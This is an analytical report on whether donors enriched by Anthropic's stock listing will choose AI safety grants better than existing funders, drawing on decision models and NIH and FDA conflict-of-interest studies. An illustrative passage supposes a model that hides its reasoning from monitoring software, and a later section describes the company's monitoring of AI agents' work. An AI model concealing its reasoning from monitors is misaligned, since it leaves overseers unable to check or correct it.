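# Will donors enriched by AI companies be better informed than today's AI safety funders?

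## Who are the new donors, and what would it mean for them to be better informed?

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. AI companies and governments do some of this work. Nonprofits and universities do the rest, and they depend heavily on a small number of donors. That number is about to grow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. Its founders have promised to give away most of their shares, and about half of its staff take part in a company programme for donating theirs.

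Some people argue that AI company employees who donate in a few years should be better informed than anyone who donates today, because they see what new systems can do before the public does and everyone's understanding of AI improves each year. A funder who accepts this argument might hold its money for a few years, or spend it on another cause and leave AI safety to the new donors. Either choice delays or cancels work that could start now, so it matters whether the new donors will be better informed.

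There is also an argument for giving sooner. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Jeff Kaufman, who directs a project at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reasoned in December 2025 that if certain charities will receive much more money next year, a dollar is worth more to them this year. His argument doesn't address how well later donors will choose, but it implies that for waiting to be worthwhile, they would have to choose well enough to make up for the lower value of each dollar.

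### The donors and their money

The new donors, or AI-enriched donors, are founders, employees and investors whose giving comes from shares in an AI company, and charitable funds that hold such shares.

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their holding. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued the pledges at $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share. Transformer had valued them at $37.8 billion in March, when the company's latest private valuation was $380 billion. In its prospectus for prospective shareholders, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026), and the founders have not settled amounts, dates or recipients. They would keep a majority of the vote on general shareholder matters even if they gave the shares away, because Anthropic's *Form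 S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provides for a single special share, with no economic value, that gives a company they own 50.1% of that vote.

Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. When they donate shares, the company adds three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff and one for each one donated by newer staff, so a $1 million gift from an early employee becomes $4 million. Canelakes cited an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares and that Anthropic would match these with about $53 billion more, with both figures based on a share price of $95. If every pledged share is matched, roughly two-thirds of the pledged value comes from longer-serving staff. The staff money therefore reflects the views of early employees more than a headcount would suggest.

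Investors are a more mixed group. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among the company's early investors. Tallinn was funding AI safety work well before Anthropic existed. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna also invested early. Pollard reported that they have since moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit, which a spokesperson said was meant to keep them from profiting personally. All three were major AI safety donors before the listing, so it would be wrong to assume that only the new donors have ties to AI companies.

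Companies have also set up their own funds. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company wholly owns. Anthropic has put in 846.8 million shares, or 5% of the company, and its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a baseline. If the baseline is the listing price, as TechCrunch reported, the first step comes at about $124.50 a share. It is unclear whether the fund will pay for any AI safety work. The company mentions large gifts to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular populations and help for workers displaced by AI. It says it keeps its own safety research inside the business because that research also has commercial value. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving.

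The other large fund of this kind is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and can appoint its board. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, gave its holding as 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. That implies a company worth $500 billion, well below the prices now under discussion. By June 2026 OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing but had not settled on a date (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company now expects to list in the first half of 2027 and is raising money at a target value of $1.25 trillion, after investors showed too little interest in an earlier target of at least $1.4 trillion. At $1.25 trillion, a 26%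 holding would be worth $325 billion, or somewhat less if new share sales have diluted it.

The table puts the three Anthropic channels on one footing, at the listing price of $83, using the figures that Canelakes and Pollard reported.

| Channel | Approximate value at $83 a share | When most of it can move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | No timetable announced |
| Staff pledges and company match | $66 billion | Spring 2027 |
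| Founders' pledges | $112 billion | Part around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The total is about $248 billion, and it moves with the share price. TechCrunch estimated the first two channels at $156 billion on the first day of trading. Two trading days later, the same calculation gave $144 billion.

The dates in the last column come from lock-ups, agreements that stop insiders from selling or transferring shares for a time after a listing. The lock-up lasts up to 365 days for the founders and up to 180 days for most other holders, for whom it could end sooner, after the company reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that, according to the prospectus, directors, officers, consultants and current and former staff, but not the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, worth about $26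 billion at the listing price. More restricted shares can be sold in batches from 15 December onward. Earlier in 2026, the company had also let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares privately. The new donors will therefore be able to give at different times, and a few may be giving now.

Even once employees can sell their shares, their grants may be years away. Many will use a donor-advised fund, a US charitable account that gives donors an immediate tax deduction and lets them recommend grants later, with no deadline. A donor could move shares into such an account in May 2027 and choose the first recipient in 2030. Kumar Garg, the president of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches funders with scientific projects, told Pollard that putting charitable money to use is hard and doesn't happen automatically once a donor has it.

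The share that will go to AI safety is also undecided. Nonprofits in global health and animal welfare are seeking donations from the same people, and at least one Anthropic founder plans to give to a US government savings scheme for children. Anthropic's own recent commitments include $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits. It has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Still, even a small share would make a noticeable difference to AI safety funding, since one percent of $248 billion is about $2.5 billion.

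### The funders already at work

Current funders are the people and organisations that were making AI safety grants before the Anthropic listing. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz and Tuna founded to give away their Facebook fortune. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 across all its causes, including global health and animal welfare. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds they can pay into. The Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project offer similar help to people who want to give large sums to AI safety. Tallinn gives from his own fortune.

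These organisations have limits and ties of their own, and several of them hope to advise the new donors. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, reported that Coefficient Giving invites outside donors who give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds. An AI-enriched donor who joins one is delegating, which means letting an adviser or pooled fund choose the grants. This complicates the claim that the new money will be better informed, because the people who choose the grants today also choose how that donor's money is spent.

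### Four things a donor needs to know or avoid

One donor is better informed than another when its beliefs about which grants do the most good are more accurate. This requires three kinds of knowledge, as well as freedom from bias.

Knowledge of the technology covers what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving, how they fail and which safety methods work on them. The staff of AI companies have an obvious claim to this knowledge. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher, is a sharp critic of the effective altruism movement, to which many Anthropic donors have links. He told Transformer that he would be very enthusiastic to see those donors spend on making their own industry better, since they work in it every day and know it better than anyone.

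A donor also has to know which organisations exist, who runs them, what they would do with more money and whether somebody else would pay for it anyway. Much of this is never published. Grantmakers, who find, judge and follow up grants for a living, learn it through years of calls, site visits and reports. Kat Rosqueta, who runs the Center for High Impact Philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, described an "ignorance gap" in people who have worked hard in one part of the tech industry and have had little time to understand the problems that communities face. She was talking about giving in general, and her remark applies less well to AI safety, where some company staff already know the researchers socially. Even so, they may not know whether a researcher's organisation can double in size.

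Policy and politics require separate knowledge. A donor who wants better rules for AI needs to know which bills can pass, which officials will write the details, and what each kind of group may legally do. In the United States, an advocacy group under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code may lobby without the limits that apply to charities, but its donors get no tax deduction. By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given a total of $401,250 to four candidates who favour AI safety regulation, according to Transformer. These donations are evidence of interest in politics, but little evidence of skill at it.

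Donors can also be biased, meaning that their errors lean the same way each time. If a hundred donors each misjudge a grant at random, some too high and some too low, their mistakes largely cancel and total funding ends up near the right amount. If all hundred hold shares in the same company and each slightly overrates projects that suit it, their mistakes don't cancel, and adding more such donors only puts more money behind the same mistake. A stake, meaning anything a donor gains or loses when an AI company does well or badly, is one possible source of bias, though having one doesn't prove that a donor's judgement is bad. Friendship, loyalty and a shared worldview are other possible sources, and current funders can have all of these.

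A donor can be better informed in one of these ways and worse informed in another. For example, an engineer at an AI company might learn that its next model is much better at hiding its reasoning from the software that monitors it. She might then decide to fund a nonprofit that works on monitoring, without knowing that its lead researcher has just resigned or that it already has enough money for two years. A grantmaker at a current funder might know both facts about the nonprofit but be unaware of the problem with the new model. The engineer would be better at choosing which research question to fund, while the grantmaker would be better at choosing who should receive the money.

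### Gains from waiting and gains from the donors

The claim that later donors will be better informed conflates what everyone learns over time with what the new donors in particular know. By 2028, researchers will know which of today's safety methods held up, legislatures will have passed some bills and dropped others, and some nonprofits will have achieved their goals while others closed. A current funder who keeps its money until 2028 will learn all of this too, so the new donors add only what they know beyond what others know at that date.

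The total gain therefore splits into two parts:

(new donor later − current funder now) = (current funder later − current funder now) + (new donor later − current funder later)

An example with invented numbers shows why the split matters. Suppose 40 of every 100 grants a current funder makes today turn out well, and in two years the same funder, having learned more, would make 55 good grants per 100. If an AI-enriched donor would then make 60, later money does better than today's by 20 grants, 15 from the two years of learning and 5 from the donor. If the new donor would make only 50, later money still does better than today's by 10, so the claim looks true, even though the new donor would make 5 fewer good grants than the current funder would at that time.

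Each part supports a different decision. If the work can wait, learning over time is a reason for a funder to keep some money and give it later itself. This would be true even if Anthropic had never gone public. Only the second part is a reason to leave the funding to the new donors.

Early knowledge, meaning facts about AI capabilities or risks that company staff learn before the public does, goes out of date. An employee who learns of a new capability in March loses that advantage when the company announces it in June. Most of what only staff knew at the listing in November 2026 will probably be public before the founders can sell all their shares a year later. For early knowledge to improve a grant in 2028, the donor must still be close enough to the company to hear new things that year. Other advantages last longer, such as the ability to recognize good research or an understanding of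 how an AI company makes decisions, and people keep them after they leave the company. Outsiders can't gain these just by waiting, so they are the strongest reason to expect the new donors to be better informed.

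## When does knowing more outweigh having a stake in the answer?

An engineer at an AI company may know more about AI than an outside funder, but may also favor grants that suit the company. She will choose better overall only if her knowledge improves her decisions more than her bias worsens them. We can compare the two effects on the same scale with a simple model, and researchers who study medical grants and drug approvals have measured both in real decisions.

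### Random error and bias on one scale

Suppose a donor must divide an AI safety budget between policy work and technical research. Some share for policy work would do the most good, but nobody knows exactly what it is. The donor's error is the gap, in percentage points, between the share she chooses and the best one. The loss is the square of the error, so a miss of 20 points is four times as bad as a miss of 10. Squaring suits a budget because near the best split, the next dollar does about as much good in either area, so small errors do little harm. Much further away, the donor funds weak grants in one area instead of strong ones in the other.

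Each error is the sum of a bias, *b*, and a random error, *e*, which averages zero. Squaring the sum gives:

(b + e)² = b² + 2be + e²

Over many decisions the middle term averages zero, because *e* does. What remains is:

expected loss = (bias)² + (typical random error)²

The typical random error is the standard deviation of *e*, which is roughly the size of an ordinary miss.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an independent funder has no bias and a typical random error of 20 points, so its expected loss is 20 squared, or 400. An insider, meaning a donor who works at an AI company and holds its shares, has a typical random error of 10 points, which contributes 100 to her expected loss. Her knowledge therefore reduces the loss by 300, and she does better than the independent funder exactly when her squared bias is less than that, which means a bias under about 17 points. Her expected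 loss is 200 with a bias of 10 points, half the independent funder's, and 725 with a bias of 25 points, nearly twice the independent funder's.

More knowledge can only slightly raise the limit on how biased the insider can be and still do better than the independent funder. Even if her estimate of the best share had no random error, she would do worse once her bias passed 20 points. The limit depends mainly on how badly informed the independent funder is, so an estimate of what company staff know is of little use without a similar estimate for outsiders.

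The limit on the insider's bias also depends on how loss and error are modeled. It would be about 15 points instead of 17 if the loss were the plain distance from the best share and random errors followed a bell curve. An independent funder can be biased too. If its bias is 10 points, its expected loss rises to 500, and the insider does better with any bias under 20 points.

The number of donors matters more than either of these. Suppose a hundred insiders and a hundred independent funders each choose a share, and each group's money follows its average. If everyone's random errors are unrelated, averaging divides the squared random error by a hundred, to 4 for the independent funders and 1 for the insiders. This shrinks the insiders' advantage from knowledge from 300 to 3, which a shared bias of 2 points is enough to cancel. But people at one company read the same documents and argue with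 each other, so their random errors tend to move together. Correlation measures this on a scale from 0, for unrelated errors, to 1, for errors that always move in step. If the correlation is 0.5 within each group of a hundred, the insiders' knowledge can outweigh a shared bias of up to about 12 points. Anthropic alone has thousands of potential donors, so their shared bias could be too large for the group even if it would be tolerable in a single donor.

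### What happens when both kinds of donor give

If an independent funder and an insider have equal budgets and each follows their own view, the share of their joint money that goes to policy work is the average of their two shares. When their random errors are unrelated, the squared random error of the average is (400 + 100) / 4, or 125. Averaging also halves the insider's bias, so the squared bias falls to a quarter. The expected loss is then 150 if her bias is 10 points and 281 if it is 25. In both cases, this is lower than the expected loss if either donor alone decided how to split the money.

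The gain shrinks if the two donors tend to make the same mistakes. With these numbers, each 0.1 increase in the correlation between their errors adds 10 to the expected loss.

| Who decides | Loss if the insider's bias is 10 | Loss if the insider's bias is 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent funder alone | 400 | 400 |
| Insider alone | 200 | 725 |
| Average, unrelated errors | 150 | 281 |
| Average, correlation of 0.5 | 200 | 331 |
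| Average, correlation of 1 | 250 | 381 |

When the bias is small, adding the independent funder's money no longer improves on the insider's split once the correlation reaches 0.5, and makes it worse above that. When the bias is large, the average beats both donors even at a correlation of 1, because diluting the bias helps so much.

AI safety funders may make the same mistakes because they read the same papers, know many of the same researchers and ask the same few organisations for advice. An AI-enriched donor who joins one of Coefficient Giving's funds would add money but no independent judgement about which grants to make.

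The table also assumes equal budgets. If the insider has ten times as much to give as the independent funder and a bias of 25 points, and their errors are unrelated, their joint expected loss is about 603, closer to her 725 than to the independent funder's 400. A small funder can improve on this by looking at what the larger donor has funded before choosing its own grants.

If everyone knew that insiders gave policy work 25 points too little, an independent funder could ask an insider for her view and add 25, leaving an expected loss of only 100. Much of the harm from a stake therefore comes from not knowing how large a bias it causes. Someone who sees that a donor holds shares can guess which way she leans, but can't tell whether she leans by 2 points or 25.

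### Asking an insider, or leaving the decision to her

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a similar problem, in which a well-informed adviser sends a message to a decision-maker with slightly different aims. The decision-maker expects exaggeration and discounts the message, and the adviser knows this. When neither can gain by behaving differently, the adviser reveals only a range that contains the truth. The advice becomes more informative as their aims get closer.

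The budget example shows how much information can get lost. Suppose that any share from 0 to 100% is equally likely to be best for policy work, that the insider knows which one is, and that she would like the funder to spend 10 points more than that. She can credibly tell the funder only whether the best share is above or below 30%. The funder then picks the middle of that range, either 15% or 65%. If the best share is exactly 30%, the insider would like 40%, which is equally far from 15% and 65%, so she has no reason to lie about which side of the line it falls on. The funder's expected loss is about 308, compared with 100 if the insider made the decision herself. With a bias of 25 points, nothing she says is credible, so the funder picks 50% and has an expected loss of 833, compared with 625 if she decides.

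Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found more generally that a decision-maker does better by delegating to a better-informed person than by asking for their advice, as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to the decision-maker's own uncertainty. In the budget example, delegation stops being worthwhile at a bias of about 29 points. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

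A current funder that leaves AI safety to the new donors is close to delegating, because it lets them decide which work happens even though it keeps its own money. Dessein's condition is therefore relevant, and the funder needs to compare the donors' likely bias with its own uncertainty.

The adviser in these models knows the truth and slants it on purpose, whereas a real donor may believe what she says. An engineer who sincerely overrates her company's approach to safety would report her beliefs honestly, so a funder could learn more by talking to her than the models imply. The funder would still have to work out how far to correct for her enthusiasm.

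*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) extends the model to a leader with two possible advisers, one who shares most of her aims but knows less and one who knows more but is more biased. As in the budget example, her loss is the squared distance from the best policy. When both biases are small, she should consult both advisers. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, she should consult only that adviser, and if it grows further, only the friendly one. She drops the friendly adviser in the middle case because each message moves her decision less when she hears two. The better-informed adviser can then exaggerate with less risk of overshooting, and may stop telling the truth.

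A second opinion can reduce what a strategic adviser reveals. This problem doesn't arise when donors spend their own money, since they don't need to persuade anyone. It could arise if a current funder brought AI company staff onto a panel to advise on its grants.

### Scientists who judge work close to their own

The size of a bias and the value of extra knowledge are both hard to measure, because people rarely find out what the best decision would have been. Medical research funding allows an unusually good test of both. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, asks committees of working scientists to rank grant applications. A scientist who works on the same subject as an applicant can judge the application better, but may also want that subject to get more money.

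*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) measured the effects of both reviewers' expertise and their bias. The 2013 draft covers 93,558 applications that 36,785 scientists submitted between 1992 and 2005. Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would have confused closeness with quality. She therefore compared applicants who were reviewed at the same meeting and were cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of "permanent" members. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary members, who join for particular applications. Permanent and temporary members have similar scientific records, and many people serve as both at different times.

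Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Applicants for these grants have often nearly finished the first part of the research, and they tend to publish it whether or not they get the money. She matched each application to papers the applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, and used citations to those papers to measure quality.

Such data can distinguish bias from expertise. A biased committee favours close applicants whether their work is good or bad, while an expert committee responds more strongly to quality, which helps close applicants with good proposals and hurts those with poor ones. Li found both effects. Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by about 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. About 0.5 points of this was bias, as large an effect as a quarter of a standard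 deviation in the quality of the application. The link between quality and funding was also more than 50% stronger when an applicant was close to a permanent member.

To find the net effect, Li simulated what would have happened if the committees had treated these applicants like any others. About 2,500 applications would have switched between funded and rejected, and the quality of the funded research would have fallen by 2 to 3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the published estimate at around 3%. Knowledge outweighed bias only slightly, and according to the published abstract, expertise "weakly" dominates.

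With a result this close, bias could easily outweigh knowledge for AI company staff. NIH rules kept an applicant's co-authors, advisers and colleagues out of the discussion, so Li's estimate of bias leaves out the closest relationships. The reviewers she studied had no shares whose value depended on the decision. Each was also one of about 30 people at a typical meeting, whereas an AI-enriched donor can fund a friend without asking anyone. The donor may also gain less from knowledge, since NIH reviewers already knew the applicants' published work, while an engineer may know little about the organisations asking for money.

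Citations also come from the same scientific community as the reviewers. If a whole field overrates a topic, its members will both fund and cite work on it, and the bias won't show up in citation counts. Li acknowledged a version of this problem, that scientists may attract citations because they are well known. The problem would be at least as serious in AI safety, where many of the researchers who could judge a grant's success work at AI companies or hope to.

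Experts don't always favour work like their own. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* (2016) cites a blinded-review experiment in which reviewers gave harsher marks to applications closer to their own subject. An engineer who knows why a safety method fails on large models might be tougher on a proposal to use it than an outside funder would be.

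The NIH committees also differed greatly. In the bottom quarter to a third, better applications were less likely to get funded. A one-standard-deviation improvement in quality raised the chance of funding by about 6.3% at the median committee and 13.3% at the 75th-percentile committee. Ignoring members' closeness to applicants would have lowered the median figure to 4.7%, so how good the committee was mattered more than closeness. If donors vary as much, a current funder would learn more from a particular AI-enriched donor's record than from an average for all of them.

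### Drug advisers with ties to the company

The NIH reviewers' interest was in their own field, so Li's results don't show how a financial interest affects judgment. Many researchers have studied this in the committees of outside experts that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new medicines. Some members own shares in the company seeking approval (the sponsor) or in its competitors, and others earn fees from these companies.

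Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Advisers with ties only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour as advisers with no ties, which would raise an even chance to about 60%. For those who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high, which would raise an even chance to about 83%. Advisers with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, a difference that could be due to chance. Advisers who owned shares only in the sponsor were also more likely to vote in its favour, according to *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, a Milbank Quarterly press release about the study.

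These figures show which way people leaned, but a favourable vote can be correct, and someone who has worked with a company may understand its drug better than other advisers do. In *Experts and Financial Ties*, Kyle and Camara tried to separate skill from bias using advisers' votes, publications and grants. They found that advisers with industry ties were more likely to vote for a drug and were also more skilled. They estimated that removing the ties would have changed the probability of a favourable vote only slightly.

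In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found that FDA advisers with conflicts of interest were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the agency's narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely under a broader one. After Congress passed a law that in effect excluded advisers with conflicts, the average expertise of committee members fell sharply, and the remaining members voted for approval more often. If the law was meant to make committees tougher on drug companies, it had the opposite effect.

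There is also some weak evidence on accuracy. According to the trade site Policy & Medicine, Cooper and Golec found that committees containing members with conflicts of interest agreed more often with the FDA's final decision and with the stock market's predictions. But the FDA considers the committee's vote when it decides, so agreement with the FDA doesn't prove that the committee was right. Golec's work on this subject also had an industry connection. The National Center for Health Research's *FDA Panels* notes that he was writing a report for an institute funded by a former drug company chief executive. The findings may still be right, but a reader might want to see the same result from researchers without such a link.

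A systematic review by Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (2026), *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, covered 18 studies. The evidence that financial ties affect committee members' votes was mixed, and some studies found no significant link. The results were much more consistent for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Speakers with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of speaking in favour of the product compared with speakers without them.

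The contrast between members and speakers probably comes partly from how each group is selected. The FDA chooses its advisers and checks their finances before each meeting. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), from GAO, the US government's audit office, looked at 17 meetings on opioids between 2018 and 2025, with an average of about 29 members invited to each. The checks led to members sitting out a meeting 15 times, and the FDA gave only one waiver for a financial conflict. Speakers volunteer, and people who already like a drug may be more likely both to work with its maker and to speak up for it. Their testimony therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from money.

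AI-enriched donors are also self-selected, and nobody checks their finances before they make a grant. Their self-selection could work against company interests as well as for them, because employees who give to AI safety are likely to be more worried about AI than colleagues who don't. A donor's decision is also final, whereas an FDA adviser casts one vote among many. *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, a study of the FDA's panels, found that discussion among advisers made their decisions significantly more accurate, a benefit that donors who choose alone don't get.

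### Larger stakes, and ties to one company or several

The sums involved are much larger for Anthropic staff than for FDA advisers. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) found that advisers' interests were most often worth between $10,000 and $49,999. The shares that Anthropic staff have pledged average more than $8 million per participating employee, although early employees hold far more than recent ones. The pledges exclude the shares staff are keeping, which for many are probably most of their wealth.

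A larger holding doesn't necessarily produce a proportionally larger bias, because one decision may have almost no effect on the holding's value. *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?* (Golec and Vernon, 2009) found that committee meetings had weak or statistically insignificant effects on drug companies' share prices, so most advisers who owned shares had little to gain from their votes. Individual AI safety grants probably have similarly little effect on the value of donors' shares. Suppose a donor keeps $10 million in shares and gives $1 million to a group that campaigns for stricter AI laws. If the gift raises the chance of a new law by 0.1 percentage points, and the law would cut the share price by 10%, the donor's expected loss is $1,000, which is unlikely to sway someone willing to give away $1 million.

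Yet Pham-Kanter's advisers leaned toward the sponsor even though they had little to gain, and those who sat on its advisory boards leaned most. Those advisers had a working relationship with the company as well as a financial one. This pattern fits a bias from familiarity or loyalty better than one from calculating profits. Company staff have a much closer relationship with their employer than an adviser who attends a few meetings a year, so research on employees' attachment to their own companies is more relevant here than the FDA studies.

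Most AI company staff also resemble the advisers with ties only to the sponsor, since their salary, shares and colleagues all come from one company. If ties to competitors do cancel a bias, an investor with shares in several AI companies might judge more fairly than an employee of one. Pham-Kanter's data only weakly support the idea that competing ties cancel bias. Based on the significance levels she reported, her odds ratios for the two groups, 1.49 and 1.16, differ by about one standard error (a measure of how much chance could move the result), so the true effects could be the same.

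Even if ties to several companies reduce bias among drug advisers, they may not do so for every kind of AI safety grant. Approval of one company's drug can take sales from its competitors, so someone with shares in both the company and a competitor has conflicting interests. So does someone with shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI when considering a grant to test whether Anthropic's models are safer than OpenAI's. But a law that slowed down every AI company could lower the value of all of an investor's shares at once, so an investor with shares in five AI companies has no more reason to be neutral about it than an employee with shares in one.

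## What do AI company staff learn before outsiders, and can they use it when they give?

Staff at an AI company can use a new model before its release and watch AI take over parts of the company's research. Some also hear about safety failures and attempts at misuse as they happen, and can see how much weight the company really gives to safety. This knowledge makes them better donors only if they get it early enough to act on it, interpret it correctly and are free to use it.

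### What staff see first

Outsiders judge the speed of AI progress mostly from released models, which can mislead them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that the public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds its own successors.) Adding Anthropic's unreleased models rules out that view and raises one estimate of the speedup from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

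Staff also see how much of the research AI does. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it AI did. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it ran without people.

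Safety problems are a third example of what staff learn early. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply to a critic from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei said the company had seen concerning results in "bio uplift trials", which test whether a model helps people do dangerous biological work, and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. The employees who ran those trials could have moved their donations toward pandemic defences before the company said anything publicly.

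How seriously a company takes safety is harder to observe, even from inside. Anthropic published how it divided its computing power between safety research and other work in one week of July 2026, but cautioned that safety research often needs much less computing power than training a large model, so the split is a poor measure of effort. An employee might learn more from seeing whether managers delay a launch when the safety team objects.

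### Few employees see the whole picture

Many of Anthropic's employees have jobs that don't involve this information. The company's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week for further checks and sends only the 50 or so most serious to human reviewers. An engineer who builds billing software may know no more about those 50 than a reader of the company's public reports.

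Employees can also be wrong about their own company. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes false beliefs that spread among Anthropic staff and made the company look safer than it was. The largest were that Anthropic wouldn't push forward the most advanced AI and that its safety policy would stop it from imposing large risks. An outsider who read the policy closely might have been better informed than an employee who relied on what colleagues said about it.

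Direct experience of a model doesn't always produce a good estimate of its effects. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about Mythos Preview, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* that it thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because studies have found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, judged that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because it is difficult to get accurate answers to such questions.

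Most employees therefore have much less early knowledge than the company as a whole. A donor who tests new models may know a great deal that outsiders don't, but a typical donor from the same company may have little advantage beyond hearing the gossip.

### How long the lead lasts

Several facts about Anthropic have fairly clear dates for when staff could have known them and when the public found out. The table gives the gap for four of them.

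| Fact | When staff could know it | When it became public | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How capable Mythos Preview was | By March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | At least 1 to 5 weeks |
| Claude led 26% of research and development | August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 2 to 7 weeks |
| Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions | September 2026 | By 27 October 2026 | Up to 4 to 8 weeks |
| AI might already be doubling the speed of research | By mid-August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | About 12 weeks |

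The first lead was short but valuable, because the new model was so much better than the last. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Mythos Preview improved on Anthropic's previous model, released two months earlier, by as much as earlier models had improved in six to nine months. Its writer had recently tried to predict the pace of progress and admitted to missing the jump completely. A researcher who used the model in March knew that AI was improving faster than outsiders thought.

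The second lead is longer than the table suggests, because staff could see Claude take over more of their work from February onward, while nobody outside the company had the August figure until September. The same post covered the company's use of computing power from 13 to 20 July, about eight weeks before the post came out.

The longest lead in the table concerns a claim that Anthropic stated differently in public and in private. In August, the company said in a public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported on 14 August. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just under twofold. The company thought this estimate was more likely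 too high than too low, but said that an overall speed-up of more than twofold seemed "plausible". METR used figures in the private report to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI-driven research. By then, staff who had read the private report had been able to consider that possibility for about three months.

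All four leads concern facts that eventually became public, so they can't show how long staff keep an advantage on facts the company never publishes. The nonprofit METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could help other AI developers. The removed material included an analysis of what might slow the acceleration, and an employee who has seen it could stay ahead of the public for years.

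Some outsiders see this material too. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR's researchers probably now understand the company's overall speed better than most of its employees do. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic said it planned to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

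Other outsiders can infer some of what company staff know from public numbers. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, started from Anthropic's claim that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was of similar quality, he calculated that AI coding tools had more than doubled each researcher's output. His method needs no access to the company, though some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions.

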